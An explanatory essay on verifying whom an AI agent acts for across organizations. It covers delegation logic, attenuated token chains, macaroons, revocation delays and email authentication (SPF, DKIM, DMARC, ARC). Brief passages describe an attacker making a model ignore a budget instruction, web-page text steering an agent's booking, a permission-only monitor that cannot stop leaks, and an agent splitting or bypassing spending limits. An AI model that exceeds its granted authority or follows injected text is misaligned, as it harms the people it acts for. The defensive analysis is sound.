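# Verifying whom an AI agent acts for across organizations

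## Who is behind an agent's request

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to work toward a goal in steps. It plans, acts through software tools, and uses the results to plan again. Companies and private users now let agents send requests to other organizations to buy goods, file insurance claims or book travel. The receiving organization has to decide whether to honor a request without seeing who made it. An agent's request has at least two parties behind it, the company that runs the agent and the person or firm the agent works for. Verifying whom an agent acts for means getting evidence about both parties, and about what the person or firm allowed the agent to do.

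Suppose Ana, an employee of the company Acme, asks a software travel agent to book her a room at the hotel Belmar for two nights, at no more than €200 a night, and to charge Acme. A third company, Orbit, runs the agent, which sends Belmar a request over the web. Orbit is the operator. Belmar is the relying party, the organization that receives the request and decides whether to honor it. The principal is whoever the agent acts for, which could be Ana, or Acme through Ana. The difference matters because Ana can authorize the agent to act for her, but only Acme can say whether she may spend its money.

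### Four claims that can come apart

Belmar may want to verify four things:

1. Orbit's software sent the request.
2. The software acts for Ana, or for Acme.
3. Ana or Acme allowed this booking.
4. The request is fresh and unaltered.

Suppose a stranger opens an account at Orbit, types in Ana's name and asks for the room. Orbit's software did send the request, but Ana has nothing to do with it. In the reverse case, Ana gives the password for her Belmar guest account to some other booking tool. That tool does act for Ana, but Orbit has no part in the request. Belmar will probably mistake the tool for Ana, because it logs in with her password. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes such password sharing as already common.

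An agent's request can lack permission even when the sender and principal are both genuine. Orbit's agent, working for Ana, might book a week in a €450-a-night suite that she didn't ask for. Or it might book exactly what she asked for, even though Acme's travel rules require staff to use a cheaper hotel nearby. In the second case, Ana allowed the booking but Acme did not, so whether Belmar should treat it as permitted depends on who is supposed to pay.

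Someone could copy a valid request from a log and send it again the next day, causing Belmar to hold two rooms for Ana. An intermediary could also change 12 March to 21 March before the request arrives. But even a fresh, unaltered request proves little by itself, since a fraudster can write one from scratch.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) gives a similar list of what an organization does not know when it accepts an unregistered customer agent: who the customer is, whether the customer authorized the agent, how far that authority goes, and whether the agent is still the one the customer configured. The last item goes beyond the four claims. Orbit can swap the model or rewrite its instructions and keep the same name, which is why *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) asks for a way to check which model and prompt are running.

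Even that would not show how the agent will behave. The same model can give different outputs on the same input, so a credential for what an agent is cannot guarantee what it will do, as Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) point out in *AI Identity*. All four claims can be true of a booking, and Ana can still hate it. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) treats identity and reliability as separate matters that each need their own evidence.

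### The three properties in South et al.

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) gives an influential statement of the problem. It defines authenticated delegation as instructing an AI system so that third parties can verify that they are dealing with an AI agent, that it acts on behalf of a specific human user, and that it has the permissions it needs for specific actions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the problem similarly, as establishing which agent did what, on whose behalf and with what authorization.

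The properties about the user and the permissions match Belmar's questions well. The property of being an AI agent doesn't establish that the agent comes from Orbit, although the credentials that South and colleagues propose do include an identifier for the agent. Their list omits freshness, but their design provides it through signatures and expiry times. The principal in their definition is always a human. An organization like Acme appears mainly as a place where Ana has a user account, which isn't enough for a hotel that wants to know who will pay the invoice.

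South and colleagues also separate authentication, which confirms an identity, from authorization, which determines what that identity may do. In their example of a holiday booking, a user could paste a credit card number into the agent's prompt and tell it to stay within budget. That limit holds only if the model follows the instruction, and an attacker may get the model to ignore it. They prefer that the booking service store the card and enforce an explicit spending limit. Similarly, Ana's €200 cap does some good as an instruction to Orbit's agent, but Belmar can enforce it only if the cap reaches Belmar in a form that Belmar can check.

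Weak evidence also hurts honest parties. In another of their examples, a hospital's agent sends claims to an insurer's agent. An impostor could file fraudulent claims in the hospital's name, and the insurer could reject valid claims because it doubts their source.

### Signatures, keys and tokens

Most proposals build on a few older tools, including digital signatures. To use one, Orbit creates two mathematically linked keys, a private key that it keeps secret and a public key that it publishes. Orbit's software uses the private key to compute a short string, the signature, from the booking request and sends it with the request. Belmar checks the signature against the request and the public key. The check fails if anyone has changed a signed character or signed with another key.

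A signature protects only the parts of the message it covers. If Orbit signs the web address but not the dates, someone could change the dates and the signature would still be valid. A copied request also keeps its valid signature, so Belmar needs a timestamp or a single-use number to detect copies. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) lists both weaknesses, insufficient coverage and signature replay, in the security section of its standard for signed web requests.

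Belmar still has to find Orbit's public key, and it cannot accept one that arrives with the request, because a forger would send his own. The usual answer is to look the key up by domain name, as mail systems do when they check a sending domain. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) proposes a header that helps the receiver find the sender's keys, and a standard web address at which the sender serves them. Belmar would fetch the key from, say, orbit.example. It then knows that somebody with control of that domain's keys signed the request, but not whether the domain belongs to the company it has in mind. A fraudster who registers orbit-bookings.example can publish keys there and pass the same check. Belmar needs other evidence to tie a domain to a real company, and evidence that ties a request to Ana in person also takes away some of her privacy.

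Orbit's signature is no evidence of what Ana wants, so designers usually turn to access tokens for that. An access token is a data object that an authorization server issues with the account holder's approval, and the agent presents it in place of the account holder's password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012) describes the token as representing the scope and duration of the grant. The easy case is when Ana has an account at Belmar. She logs in there and approves Orbit's agent for bookings of up to €200 a night, and Belmar's own server issues the token. Belmar can rely on the token because Belmar made it. If the authority comes from Acme, then Acme's server issues the token, and Belmar has to decide whether to trust a token from a server it has never dealt with.

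The typical token is a bearer token, which works for whoever holds it. NIST warns that such tokens and API keys, which are similar static passwords for software, often lie unprotected in configuration files and logs. A dishonest hotel that receives a token from Orbit's agent could also use it at Belmar. An issuer can prevent this by naming in the token the one server that should accept it, but many deployments have found this too cumbersome, according to the specification for the standard remedy for token theft.

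Their remedy is proof of possession, which Fett, Campbell and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, set out in these steps:

1. Orbit's agent asks for a token and proves that it holds a private key.
2. The authorization server ties the token to the matching public key.
3. With each later request, the agent sends a new signed proof. The proof covers the type of request, its web address, the time, a unique identifier and a fingerprint of the token.
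4. Belmar checks that the key behind the proof is the key to which the server tied the token.

A thief who has the token but not the private key cannot use it. However, the proof does not cover the body of the request or the query part of the address, so Ana's dates and price depend on the encrypted connection for protection. Malicious code running inside the agent may also be able to use the key to produce valid proofs. Fett and colleagues state that the mechanism does not authenticate the client. It shows that whoever uses the token holds the right key, but not whether that party is Orbit.

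Many organizations don't yet use even this. Otsuka and colleagues cite figures showing that 45.6% of organizations run agents on shared API keys, while only 21.9% treat agents as identities in their own right. If all Orbit agents shared one key at Belmar, Belmar could not tell Ana's agent from any other customer's, or from a thief with a copy of the key.

### Why the organizational boundary makes this hard

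Inside one company, most of this is routine. Say Ana asks an Acme agent to book a meeting room in Acme's calendar. Acme's login system confirms the identities of both Ana and the agent. Acme's IT staff set the policy, and they can centrally cut off her agent's access when she leaves the company. In *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white paper for the standards body OpenID Foundation, South (2025) considers existing methods effective within a single trust domain, the set of systems whose identities one organization issues and manages. South finds significant gaps once an agent crosses into another domain.

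No login system covers Acme, Orbit and Belmar together, so Belmar cannot look Ana up in Acme's staff directory. Some companies identify their own programs by inspecting the machines they run on, but a hotel like Belmar cannot see Orbit's servers. The companies also have no shared policy. Acme may require staff to get a manager's approval above €200, but Belmar knows neither the rule nor the managers. Often there is no earlier contract, as Orbit's agent may have found Belmar in a directory seconds before it tried to book. If Acme dismisses Ana and closes her account, a token that Orbit already holds may keep working at Belmar until it expires or somebody tells Belmar.

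Companies have linked their login systems through arrangements called federation. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that classical federation assumes a stable human identity, a login with a clear beginning and end, and a trust relationship that the parties set up in advance. Agents don't fit these assumptions, because they start helper agents on demand and one action may cross four or five trust boundaries. If Orbit's agent passes the payment to another firm's agent, this creates a delegation chain that no single organization can assemble or verify in full.

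How much Belmar has to verify depends on what the parties already share. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, classify deployments by the minimum governance that all their agents share. In Acme's meeting room, one organization governs everything. A corporate travel marketplace that Orbit and Belmar had both joined would be a federated case, with common rules. The marketplace could check members when they join and expel those that cheat, so Belmar could accept less evidence for each request. On the open web, nobody vouches for a newcomer, and Reid and colleagues describe trust there as "verified or absent". A hotel can end up in that situation without choosing to, because customers may send agents to a booking page that it built for people.

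Researchers disagree about how new the problem is. South and colleagues think delegation to an agent need not differ much from letting a calendar application read one's appointments. Otsuka and colleagues think agent identity needs a design from first principles and can't be achieved by extending systems built for humans. Ana's booking partly supports both sides. If she has an account at Belmar, the calendar pattern works, and NIST is right that existing standards cover much of what is needed. If the authority starts at Acme and Belmar has never heard of Acme, many of the necessary components exist, but *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* finds no workable federation specification that combines them. NIST's plans reflect the same difficulty. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, left external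 agents from untrusted sources out of the project's first phase and asked the public how to handle delegation in "on behalf of" scenarios.

### Kinds of evidence

Theory can establish what a chain of grants proves when every party's software works as intended. Protocol specifications show what Belmar could check, but not whether any hotel does. Internet scans show how many organizations have published keys and policies. Attack experiments test whether the checks stop a forger, usually in a setting the experimenters built. Surveys and compulsory rules help explain why senders adopt or delay authentication. Loss records and prices help estimate what failures cost, but they omit losses that victims never report. Much of this evidence about agents is only a year or two old. Email is the natural comparison because mail servers have long had to decide whether a message comes from the domain it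 names, and researchers have measured for years how often those decisions are wrong.

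## Theory: what a chain of delegation can prove

Belmar receives only a string of bits, from which the hotel has to infer what Acme or Ana wants. Lampson, Abadi and colleagues set out rules for this kind of inference in *Authentication in Distributed Systems* (1992). They had workstations and file servers in mind, but the rules apply to a hotel and a travel agent with little change.

### The "speaks for" logic

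The parties in the logic can be people, machines, organizations or cryptographic keys. Most of its reasoning uses two kinds of statement. "A says s" means that Belmar may act as though A had made the statement s, even if A is absent and has never seen it. "A speaks for B" means that whenever A says something, Belmar may believe that B says it too. For example, if Orbit's key speaks for Orbit, a message that passes the signature check under that key counts as a message from Orbit.

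New "speaks for" facts come from the handoff rule. If X speaks for A, and X says that B speaks for A, then B speaks for A. The rule is justified because B could have asked A to repeat each message, so letting B talk directly has the same effect.

Suppose Belmar receives three signed statements:

1. Acme's key says that Ana's key speaks for Acme.
2. Ana's key says that Orbit's key speaks for Acme.
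3. Orbit's key says "book two nights at Belmar".

Belmar must also assume that Acme's key speaks for Acme. It can then apply the handoff rule to statement 1 to conclude that Ana's key speaks for Acme, and to statement 2 to conclude that Orbit's key does too. From statement 3, Belmar can therefore conclude that Acme says "book two nights at Belmar". This conclusion holds only until the first of the statements behind it expires. If Acme's statement is valid for a year and Ana's for 30 minutes, the conclusion holds for at most 30 minutes.

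This proves too much, because if Orbit's key signed "sell Acme's office furniture", Belmar would have to conclude that Acme says that too. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) classes the unconditional "speaks for" as full delegation. Its alternatives include grants limited by scope, by a condition or by how many further grants they allow, and grants that need several people's approval. Lampson and colleagues already mention a qualified form that holds only for certain statements, such as requests to read one file. For Belmar, this form would have to cover both booking hotels and passing on the authority to book them. Otherwise Ana has no right to make statement 2 in Acme's name, and the derivation fails at that step.

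The other problem is that the conclusion no longer mentions Orbit. Belmar knows only that "Acme says" something, so it cannot apply a different rule to requests that come through an agent. For this, the logic has a compound party, "B for A", which here is "Orbit for Ana". Orbit quoting Ana proves nothing about her by itself, since Orbit could be mistaken or lying. Ana signs a statement that Orbit, when it quotes her, speaks for "Orbit for Ana". Orbit then signs an acceptance, because both contribute to what the pair says and both must consent.

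Once both have signed, if Orbit sends a message quoting Ana as asking for a room, Belmar can conclude that "Orbit for Ana" asks for a room, but not that Ana herself does. The hotel can therefore give "Orbit for Ana" fewer rights than it gives Ana. For example, it might let Ana change the card on her guest account but refuse the same change from "Orbit for Ana".

### The confused deputy

An agent that works for several people can mix up their permissions even when every signature is genuine. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes the classic case, which happened at a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler had permission to write anywhere in its own directory because it stored usage statistics there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the billing file, which was in the same directory. The compiler had permission to write to that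 file, so the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

The compiler had authority from two sources, its own permission and the user's, and no way to specify which to use for each file. The company first added a command for switching between the two, but some programs needed more than two. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a single object that both identifies a file and grants permission to write to it. To have the compiler write to the billing file, the user would have had to supply a capability for that file, which he didn't have.

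Orbit is in much the same position as the compiler. Suppose Belmar accepts one Orbit key for the bookings of all Orbit's customers. Another customer, Ben, asks the agent to cancel booking 7731, which is Ana's. Orbit is allowed to cancel bookings and the signature is valid, so Belmar cancels Ana's room. With language models, the misleading request can also come from text that the agent was asked to read, as *DelegateGuard* (2026) points out.

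*Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains* (Niyikiza, 2026) applies Hardy's remedy to agents. Each token lists the tools an agent may use and the values it may give them, so an agent cannot use a token for Ben's booking to cancel Ana's. In practice, according to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, delegation to agents is often implicit, meaning that the software infers the authority from an instruction or a login session and there is no concrete grant to check.

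### A chain with numbers

Attenuation is the rule that each grant may narrow authority but never widen it. Suppose Acme allows Ana 900 dollars for a trip. Ana grants Orbit's agent 600 dollars for a hotel, and Orbit's agent grants 450 to a sub-agent that deals with Belmar. Asor (2026), in *Verifiable Attenuated Delegation for AI Agent Chains*, proposes a format in which the grants could look like this:

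| Signer | Holder | Scope | Limit | Expires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acme | Ana | All travel | $900 | 18:00 |
| Ana | Orbit's agent | Hotel | $600 | 12:00 |
| Orbit's agent | Sub-agent | Hotel | $450 | 10:15 |

Each grant also identifies its holder's public key. Every grant after the first contains a hash of the one before it, a short fingerprint that changes if any character of the original changes. Belmar checks the signatures and hashes, compares each grant with the one above it, and then compares the booking with the last grant. A room for 430 dollars passes. These attempts fail:

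| Attempt | Why Belmar refuses |
|---|---|
| The sub-agent changes its limit from $450 to $550 | The signature no longer fits the grant |
| Orbit's agent signs a grant for $700 | Ana's grant stops at $600 |
| Orbit's agent signs a grant with no limit | A missing limit counts as unlimited |
| Orbit's agent signs a grant that lasts until 15:00 | Ana's grant ends at 12:00 |
| Ana revokes her $600 grant, and someone attaches the $450 grant to an older one of hers | The hash belongs to a different grant |
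| A thief presents a copy of the chain | The thief lacks the sub-agent's private key |
| The sub-agent tries to book a room for $480 | The last grant stops at $450 |

Experiments on a similar design support this. *AIP* (2026) reports that all 600 attempted attacks failed. Only the chained version caught attempts to exceed the permitted number of grants or to evade the audit record. The paper leaves trials in real workflows between organizations for later.

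An agent can get past a spending limit by splitting the money among sub-agents. Orbit's agent can grant 450 dollars to each of two sub-agents. Both chains are valid, so the sub-agents can together spend 900 dollars, 300 more than Ana allowed. Asor's format sets no limit on the number of sub-grants and leaves that to whoever issues them. Belmar might notice if it receives both bookings, but if one goes to a different hotel, neither hotel can see the total. Unless somebody keeps a running count, Ana's 600 dollars is then only a limit on each request.

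### Macaroons and public-key chains

*Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) describes a way to achieve attenuation with very little computation. A macaroon is a token to which any holder can add conditions, called caveats, that no later holder can remove. It relies on HMAC, a keyed hash that turns a key and a message into a short value that nobody can compute without the key.

Suppose Acme has an account at Belmar. Belmar keeps a secret root key K and creates a macaroon with the identifier "id" for Acme. Acme, Ana and Orbit's agent then each add a condition, using the previous result as the key for the next hash:

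```
s0 = HMAC(K,  id)
s1 = HMAC(s0, "total at most 900")
s2 = HMAC(s1, "total at most 600")
s3 = HMAC(s2, "total at most 450")
```

The sub-agent receives the identifier, the three conditions and s3, but none of the earlier values. To delete the last condition it would need s2, which it cannot compute from s3. It could add "total at most 5,000", but that wouldn't help, because Belmar requires every condition to hold.

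To verify the macaroon, Belmar starts from K, recomputes all four values and compares the last one with the s3 it received. Nobody without K can do this, which is fine while Belmar both issues and checks the macaroon. But if Acme had created the macaroon with its own root key, Belmar would need that key to check it, and could then use the key to write any grant in Acme's name. Birgisson and colleagues acknowledge that this is a clear disadvantage compared with public-key credentials. In return, macaroons are faster to compute. On their server, an HMAC took 2.8 microseconds, while an RSA signature, a common public-key type, took 458. The difference probably matters little for agents now. *AIP* reports that in a trial with a language model, its checks added 2.35 milliseconds, less than 0.1% of the total time.

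Macaroons also allow a condition that another service must confirm. Acme could add "Acme's staff server confirms that Ana still works here". The sub-agent would fetch a fresh confirmation and send it with the booking. Belmar can check the confirmation without ever contacting the staff server, because the condition contains the necessary key in a form Belmar can decrypt.

With public keys, no one has to share a secret. Belmar uses Acme's public key to check the first grant, then uses the public key for Ana in that grant to check hers, and so on down to the sub-agent. Lampson and colleagues had noted that anyone can store or forward a certificate signed this way, and the next reader can be just as sure where it came from, even if the issuer is offline.

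In Niyikiza's draft, a holder can likewise write a narrower token without contacting the issuer, and any receiver with the issuer's public key can check the whole chain. OAuth token exchange, an existing standard, normally requires a request to the authorization server at each step, and its record of earlier agents is informational only. *AGENTCAP* (2026) checks the chain from the last grant back to the root. It also requires an explicit rule for which types of agent may delegate to which, so Acme could forbid a travel agent from delegating to a payment agent.

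### Reece's ten requirements

*Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity* (Reece, 2026) lists what a system would need before Belmar could rely on a chain from Acme. It is a single-author internet draft dated August 2026 and, like the drafts by Asor and Niyikiza, has no formal standing at the IETF. Asor wrote his format to meet the first of Reece's requirements.

Four of the ten concern authority. Every grant must stay within the one before it, and Belmar must be able to verify this from the chain alone. Whoever presents the chain must prove possession of the right key. No intermediary may change the identity of the person for whom the agent acts. Belmar must be able to check that person's rights as well as the agent's, which would have protected Ana's booking from Ben. Reece warns against solving that problem by giving the agent all of Ana's rights, since anyone who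 took over the agent would then have them too.

Another four deal with the boundary between companies. Belmar must be able to check the chain without a prior agreement with Acme for that interaction and without contacting Acme during the booking. It must be able to verify revocation notices offline and refuse a request when the notices it has are too old. The system should work over the formats and protocols that companies already use.

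The remaining two concern records and human approval. Each company should keep records that nobody can alter unnoticed, in a form that investigators can later combine into one account. The chain must also allow some actions to require a fresh decision by a person. Suppose Acme wants a manager to approve any room above 400 dollars. Each approval must apply only to one booking, at specific dates and a specific price, and must work only once. If a booking attempt is refused, the approval must remain usable. Otherwise a hostile agent could keep submitting the booking with a wrong date, and the manager would have to approve it again each time.

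Reece argues that no widely deployed mechanism lets a company verify such a chain locally and also supports revocation and joint records across companies. The draft contains little detail on implementations. Two outside projects tried the human-approval requirement, but neither yet includes the demand for approval in the chain itself. Reece reports an implementation that covers all ten requirements but leaves the details to other documents.

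### Checking offline and revoking quickly

Reece has three objections to calling Acme about every booking. The call takes time, it makes Belmar depend on Acme's servers, and it lets Acme learn where and when its agents do business. (The last is a weak objection here, because Acme will get the bill anyway.)

If Belmar checks a grant without calling Acme, it may keep honoring the grant after Acme has withdrawn it. Revocation becomes extremely hard or even impossible if the receiver checks everything offline, according to *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026). A common compromise is for Acme to publish a signed list of revoked grants. Belmar keeps a copy and stops relying on it once it passes a certain age.

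Suppose Acme dismisses Ana at 9:00, and its IT staff record the revocation at 9:04. Belmar accepts lists up to 15 minutes old. The newest list without the revocation could date from just before 9:04, so Belmar may honor Ana's chain until 9:19. Leaving aside differences between clocks, the longest possible delay is

d + min(M, L)

where d is the time Acme takes to record the revocation, M is the maximum age of the list, and L is the time that Acme's grant to Ana still has to run. Her grant runs until 18:00, so the list sets the bound, at 4 + 15 = 19 minutes. If Acme instead issued five-minute grants and kept renewing them, the bound would be 4 + 5 = 9 minutes.

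Acme's own grant to Ana has to be short. Asor recommends lifetimes of seconds to minutes for the tokens at the end of a chain, but short token lifetimes alone would not cut Ana off, because she and Orbit's agent could keep signing new five-minute grants until Acme's grant to her expired.

Short windows require more requests and make outages more disruptive. With five-minute grants, Ana's software has to contact Acme twelve times an hour, and a brief failure of Acme's server stops the agents of all its staff. With 15-minute lists, Belmar needs at least 96 downloads a day for every company whose agents it accepts, and a longer outage at Acme forces it to reject legitimate agents. *AGENTCAP* is stricter still, because it checks revocation at every step of the chain and never relies on a stored result showing that a grant was valid earlier.

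Lampson and colleagues divide certification between two servers. A well-protected server, normally offline, signs long-lived certificates. An online server countersigns them for short periods, and a certificate is valid only with both signatures. An attacker who takes over the online server can therefore delay revocation but cannot create a valid certificate.

How much delay Belmar can tolerate depends on what it sells. If the room is for next month, the hotel can still cancel the booking the next day, so a 19-minute delay hardly matters. Belmar would probably want a live check for a gift voucher that the buyer can spend at once. Reece's draft lets the permitted age of the list vary with the consequences of the action.

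### Two limits of a valid chain

The derivation for Belmar assumed that Acme's key speaks for Acme, and no signature further down the chain can prove this. A fraudster with a lookalike domain would pass every check, as with a single signed request. Reece separates obtaining a company's key, which software can do, from establishing that the key belongs to the real company, which always takes some initial act of trust. Belmar has to take that risk only once, because Acme can later use its old key to vouch for a new one, but the first time Belmar needs evidence from outside the chain.

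A valid chain also doesn't show that the agent's decision matches Ana's wish. If text on a web page leads the agent to pick a 440-dollar room above a nightclub when Ana wanted a quiet one, Belmar will find nothing wrong with the booking. An agent can also leak information while staying within its grants. *DelegateGuard* proves that a monitor which checks permissions, but not content or quantity, cannot prevent leaks to a destination that the agent may use and outsiders can observe. Finally, the agent may act outside the chain. If Orbit's agent has Ana's Belmar password, it can book through her account and ignore the 450-dollar limit.

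## Mail protocols: how a receiver checks the sending domain

Suppose Ana herself emails Belmar, writing from ana@acme.example to desk@belmar.example to ask for a late checkout on booking 7731. The basic protocol for passing mail between servers does not stop a stranger from sending the same message in her name. As Kitterman (2014) explains in *Sender Policy Framework (SPF) for Authorizing Use of Domains in Email*, any machine that puts mail into the system can use any domain name.

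Ana's message has two sender addresses. The servers exchange one, the envelope address, before they transfer the message. The other is in the From line, which Belmar's staff see.

```
MAIL FROM:<ana@acme.example>        envelope
RCPT TO:<desk@belmar.example>       envelope

From: Ana <ana@acme.example>        message
To: desk@belmar.example             message
Subject: Booking 7731               message
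```

The two sender addresses can differ for good reasons. A company that sends newsletters for Acme may put its own address on the envelope so that notices of failed delivery come back to it. A fraudster can put false addresses in both places.

### SPF: which servers may send

With the Sender Policy Framework (SPF), Acme publishes a list of the servers that may use its domain on an envelope. The list goes into the Domain Name System (DNS), the public directory that computers consult to find the servers behind a domain name. Acme's record could look like this:

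```
acme.example   "v=spf1 ip4:192.0.2.0/28 include:mailer.example -all"
```

The `ip4` entry permits 16 numeric addresses that belong to Acme's own servers. The `include` entry permits any server that passes under the record of mailer.example, Acme's newsletter company. The final entry, `-all`, makes every other server fail. Acme could write `~all` instead, which gives a "softfail" and means only that other servers are probably not authorized.

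When Acme's server connects, Belmar's server records the connecting IP address and the domain in the envelope address. It fetches that domain's SPF record and reads the entries from left to right until one matches the IP address. Ana's message comes from 192.0.2.5, which matches the `ip4` entry, so the message passes.

Some entries, such as `include`, require the receiver to make further DNS queries. Kitterman's standard allows ten such entries per check, counting those inside included records, to avoid overloading the DNS. Suppose Acme hires four outside services and each service's record contains two more includes, for a total of twelve. Mail from Acme's own servers still passes because the `ip4` entry matches first, but mail from the last service listed can produce a permanent error.

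SPF has a bigger gap because it tests only the envelope. A fraudster can register crook.example, publish an SPF record that permits his own server, and pass SPF with crook.example on the envelope and Ana's address in the From line. Acme's newsletter company could also be a weak point, since its other customers may send through the same servers. Unless the company stops them, those customers can put acme.example on an envelope and pass.

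### DKIM: a signature on the message

DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM) is a digital signature that travels with the message. Acme's server creates it as follows:

1. It computes a hash of the message body.
2. It lists the header lines it wants to protect, which must include From.
3. It hashes those lines together with the new signature header, which already contains the body hash, and signs the result with Acme's private key.

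The header it adds looks roughly like this, with the long values cut short:

```
DKIM-Signature: d=acme.example; s=march; h=from:to:subject:date;
                bh=9xTq...; b=Kf2a...
```

Here `d` is the signing domain, `h` the list of protected headers, `bh` the body hash, `b` the signature and `s` the selector, which identifies the Acme key that Belmar's server should fetch. The server looks up the public key at march._domainkey.acme.example, recomputes both hashes and checks the signature. If someone has changed "late checkout" to "refund", the body hash no longer matches. The check does not detect changes to headers that Acme left off the list.

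Selectors let Acme use several keys at once and replace them routinely. Acme can also give an outside firm a separate key and withdraw it later. Delegation in mail usually works this way because, according to *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)* (Herr and Levine, 2026), a domain owner has no generally accepted way to publish a list of other domains that may sign for it. If Acme hires Orbit to send its booking mail, Orbit would normally sign as acme.example or as a subdomain. Belmar then has no reliable way to tell Orbit's messages from Acme's own. In the terms of Lampson and colleagues, Orbit speaks for Acme, and there is no compound party "Orbit for Acme".

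A fraudster can also publish a key under crook.example, sign a message that has Ana's address in the From line, and pass DKIM for crook.example.

### DMARC: matching the domain the reader sees

DMARC, the protocol that Herr and Levine specify, connects these checks to the From line. Acme publishes one more record:

```
_dmarc.acme.example   "v=DMARC1; p=reject; rua=mailto:reports@acme.example"
```

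A message from acme.example passes DMARC if it passes SPF or DKIM for a domain that aligns with the domain in the From line. Strict alignment requires the two domains to be identical, while relaxed alignment requires only that they share an organizational domain, normally the name the company registered. A signature from mail.acme.example aligns with acme.example in relaxed mode but not in strict mode. Herr and Levine report that relaxed alignment has been enough for nearly all domain owners.

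Belmar would get these results for Ana's message and two forgeries, all with ana@acme.example in the From line:

| Message | Envelope domain | SPF | DKIM | DMARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's message | acme.example | Pass | Pass for acme.example | Pass |
| Simple forgery | acme.example | Fail | No signature | Fail |
| Forgery using the fraudster's domain | crook.example | Pass | Pass for crook.example | Fail |

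The forgery in the last row passes both older checks, but only for crook.example, which doesn't align with acme.example.

The `p` value states what Acme would like receivers to do with messages that fail:

- `none` expresses no preference.
- `quarantine` means that Acme considers such mail suspicious. Receivers typically put it in the spam folder.
- `reject` means that Acme considers the failure a clear sign that the use of its domain is not valid.

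Belmar can ignore the preference, and many receivers treat the DMARC result as one input to a larger spam filter.

The `rua` address is for aggregate reports, in which receivers summarize the mail they got from acme.example and what happened to it. A domain owner can also request failure reports about individual messages. Receivers don't have to send either kind, though the standard recommends aggregate reports. The reports help Acme find fraud, but Herr and Levine suggest that finding gaps in its own setup may matter more. Acme might start with `none`, learn from the reports that its payroll service sends unsigned mail, fix that, and only then ask receivers to reject mail that fails the check.

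### Forwarding and mailing lists

Genuine mail can fail too. Suppose Belmar's front desk automatically forwards its mail to the manager's private mailbox at another provider. That provider gets Ana's message from Belmar's server, which is not on Acme's SPF list, so SPF fails. Acme can't fix this by listing forwarders, because it doesn't know who forwards its mail. Some forwarders put their own domain on the envelope, so SPF passes for that domain, but it doesn't align with Ana's address.

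The DKIM signature stays valid after forwarding if nobody changes the signed parts, but mailing lists often change them. If Ana writes to a list for business travelers, the list's server may put "[Travel]" in front of her subject and add a footer with an unsubscribe link. Either change breaks her signature. The list also puts its own address on the envelope, so SPF can't produce an aligned pass either.

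| Path of Ana's genuine message | SPF | DKIM for acme.example | DMARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Forwarded without changes | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Forwarded with a new envelope sender | Pass for the forwarder | Pass | Pass |
| Sent through a list that edits it | Pass for the list | Fail | Fail |

If Acme's policy is `reject`, some subscribers may never see her message. This harms honest senders but doesn't affect a fraudster who never uses acme.example.

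### The DMARC revision of May 2026

The IETF published a new version of DMARC on 20 May 2026 and moved it to its Standards Track, as *IETF Publishes Updated DMARC Specification* (2026) reports. The basic test is the same, but receivers now find the organizational domain differently. They used to consult the Public Suffix List, a list of endings such as .com and .co.uk under which separate organizations register names. Volunteers maintain that list outside the DNS, and receivers with different copies could disagree about the organizational domain.

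Receivers now use a "tree walk" through the DNS. For a message from deals.acme.example, Belmar's server looks for DMARC records at deals.acme.example, acme.example and example, dropping the leftmost part of the name each time. If it finds a record only at acme.example, that is the organizational domain. A new tag, `psd`, lets the operator of an ending such as .co.uk mark it as a public suffix, so that two companies under it don't count as the same organization. According to Proofpoint, an email security company, if a name has more than eight parts, the receiver checks the full name and then skips to the last seven parts, so no name takes more than eight queries.

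Another new tag, `np`, sets a policy for subdomains that don't exist. A fraudster may write from refunds.acme.example, a name that Acme has never created. Acme can now ask receivers to reject such mail even if it keeps a milder policy for its staff's mail. The revision also drops `pct`, which let an owner ask receivers to apply the policy to only a percentage of failing messages. A test flag, `t=y`, replaces it and asks receivers not to apply the policy yet.

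According to PowerDMARC's *DMARC RFC 9989, 9990 and 9991*, a vendor's summary, the new standard now discourages `reject` for domains with ordinary user mailboxes, because of forwarding and mailing lists, and suggests `quarantine` instead. `reject` remains appropriate for domains that send only automated mail. Acme could follow this advice by using `quarantine` for acme.example and `reject` for a subdomain that only its booking software sends from.

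### ARC: signed reports from intermediaries

The Authenticated Received Chain (ARC), which the IETF published as an experiment in 2019, was an attempt to rescue genuine mail that fails after forwarding. When Ana's message reaches the travelers' list, it still passes every check. The list's server then adds three headers:

1. One records the results it saw, such as "dkim=pass" and "dmarc=pass" for acme.example.
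2. One contains a signature over the message as the list sends it on.
3. One, the seal, contains a signature over the ARC headers, including any from earlier intermediaries.

Each later intermediary can add its own numbered set. Belmar finds that the message now fails DMARC, but it also has a signed statement from the list that the message passed when the list received it.

However, a fraudster can set up his own mailing list, invent a message from Ana, and attach a signed statement that it passed DMARC. The ARC chain would still be cryptographically valid, so Belmar has to decide whether to trust the signer. Even if the signer is honest, Belmar cannot tell from the ARC headers what the list changed in the message.

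*Reclassifying ARC as Historic* (Adams and Levine, 2026) concludes that ARC works mainly where trust already exists, for example between servers in one company. For wider use, each receiver would need to know the reputation of potentially thousands of intermediaries, and attempts to build a reputation system for the whole internet have failed. Early adopters relied on lists of approved intermediaries instead. Belmar has the same problem with delegation chains, since it must still decide whom to trust even when a chain is valid.

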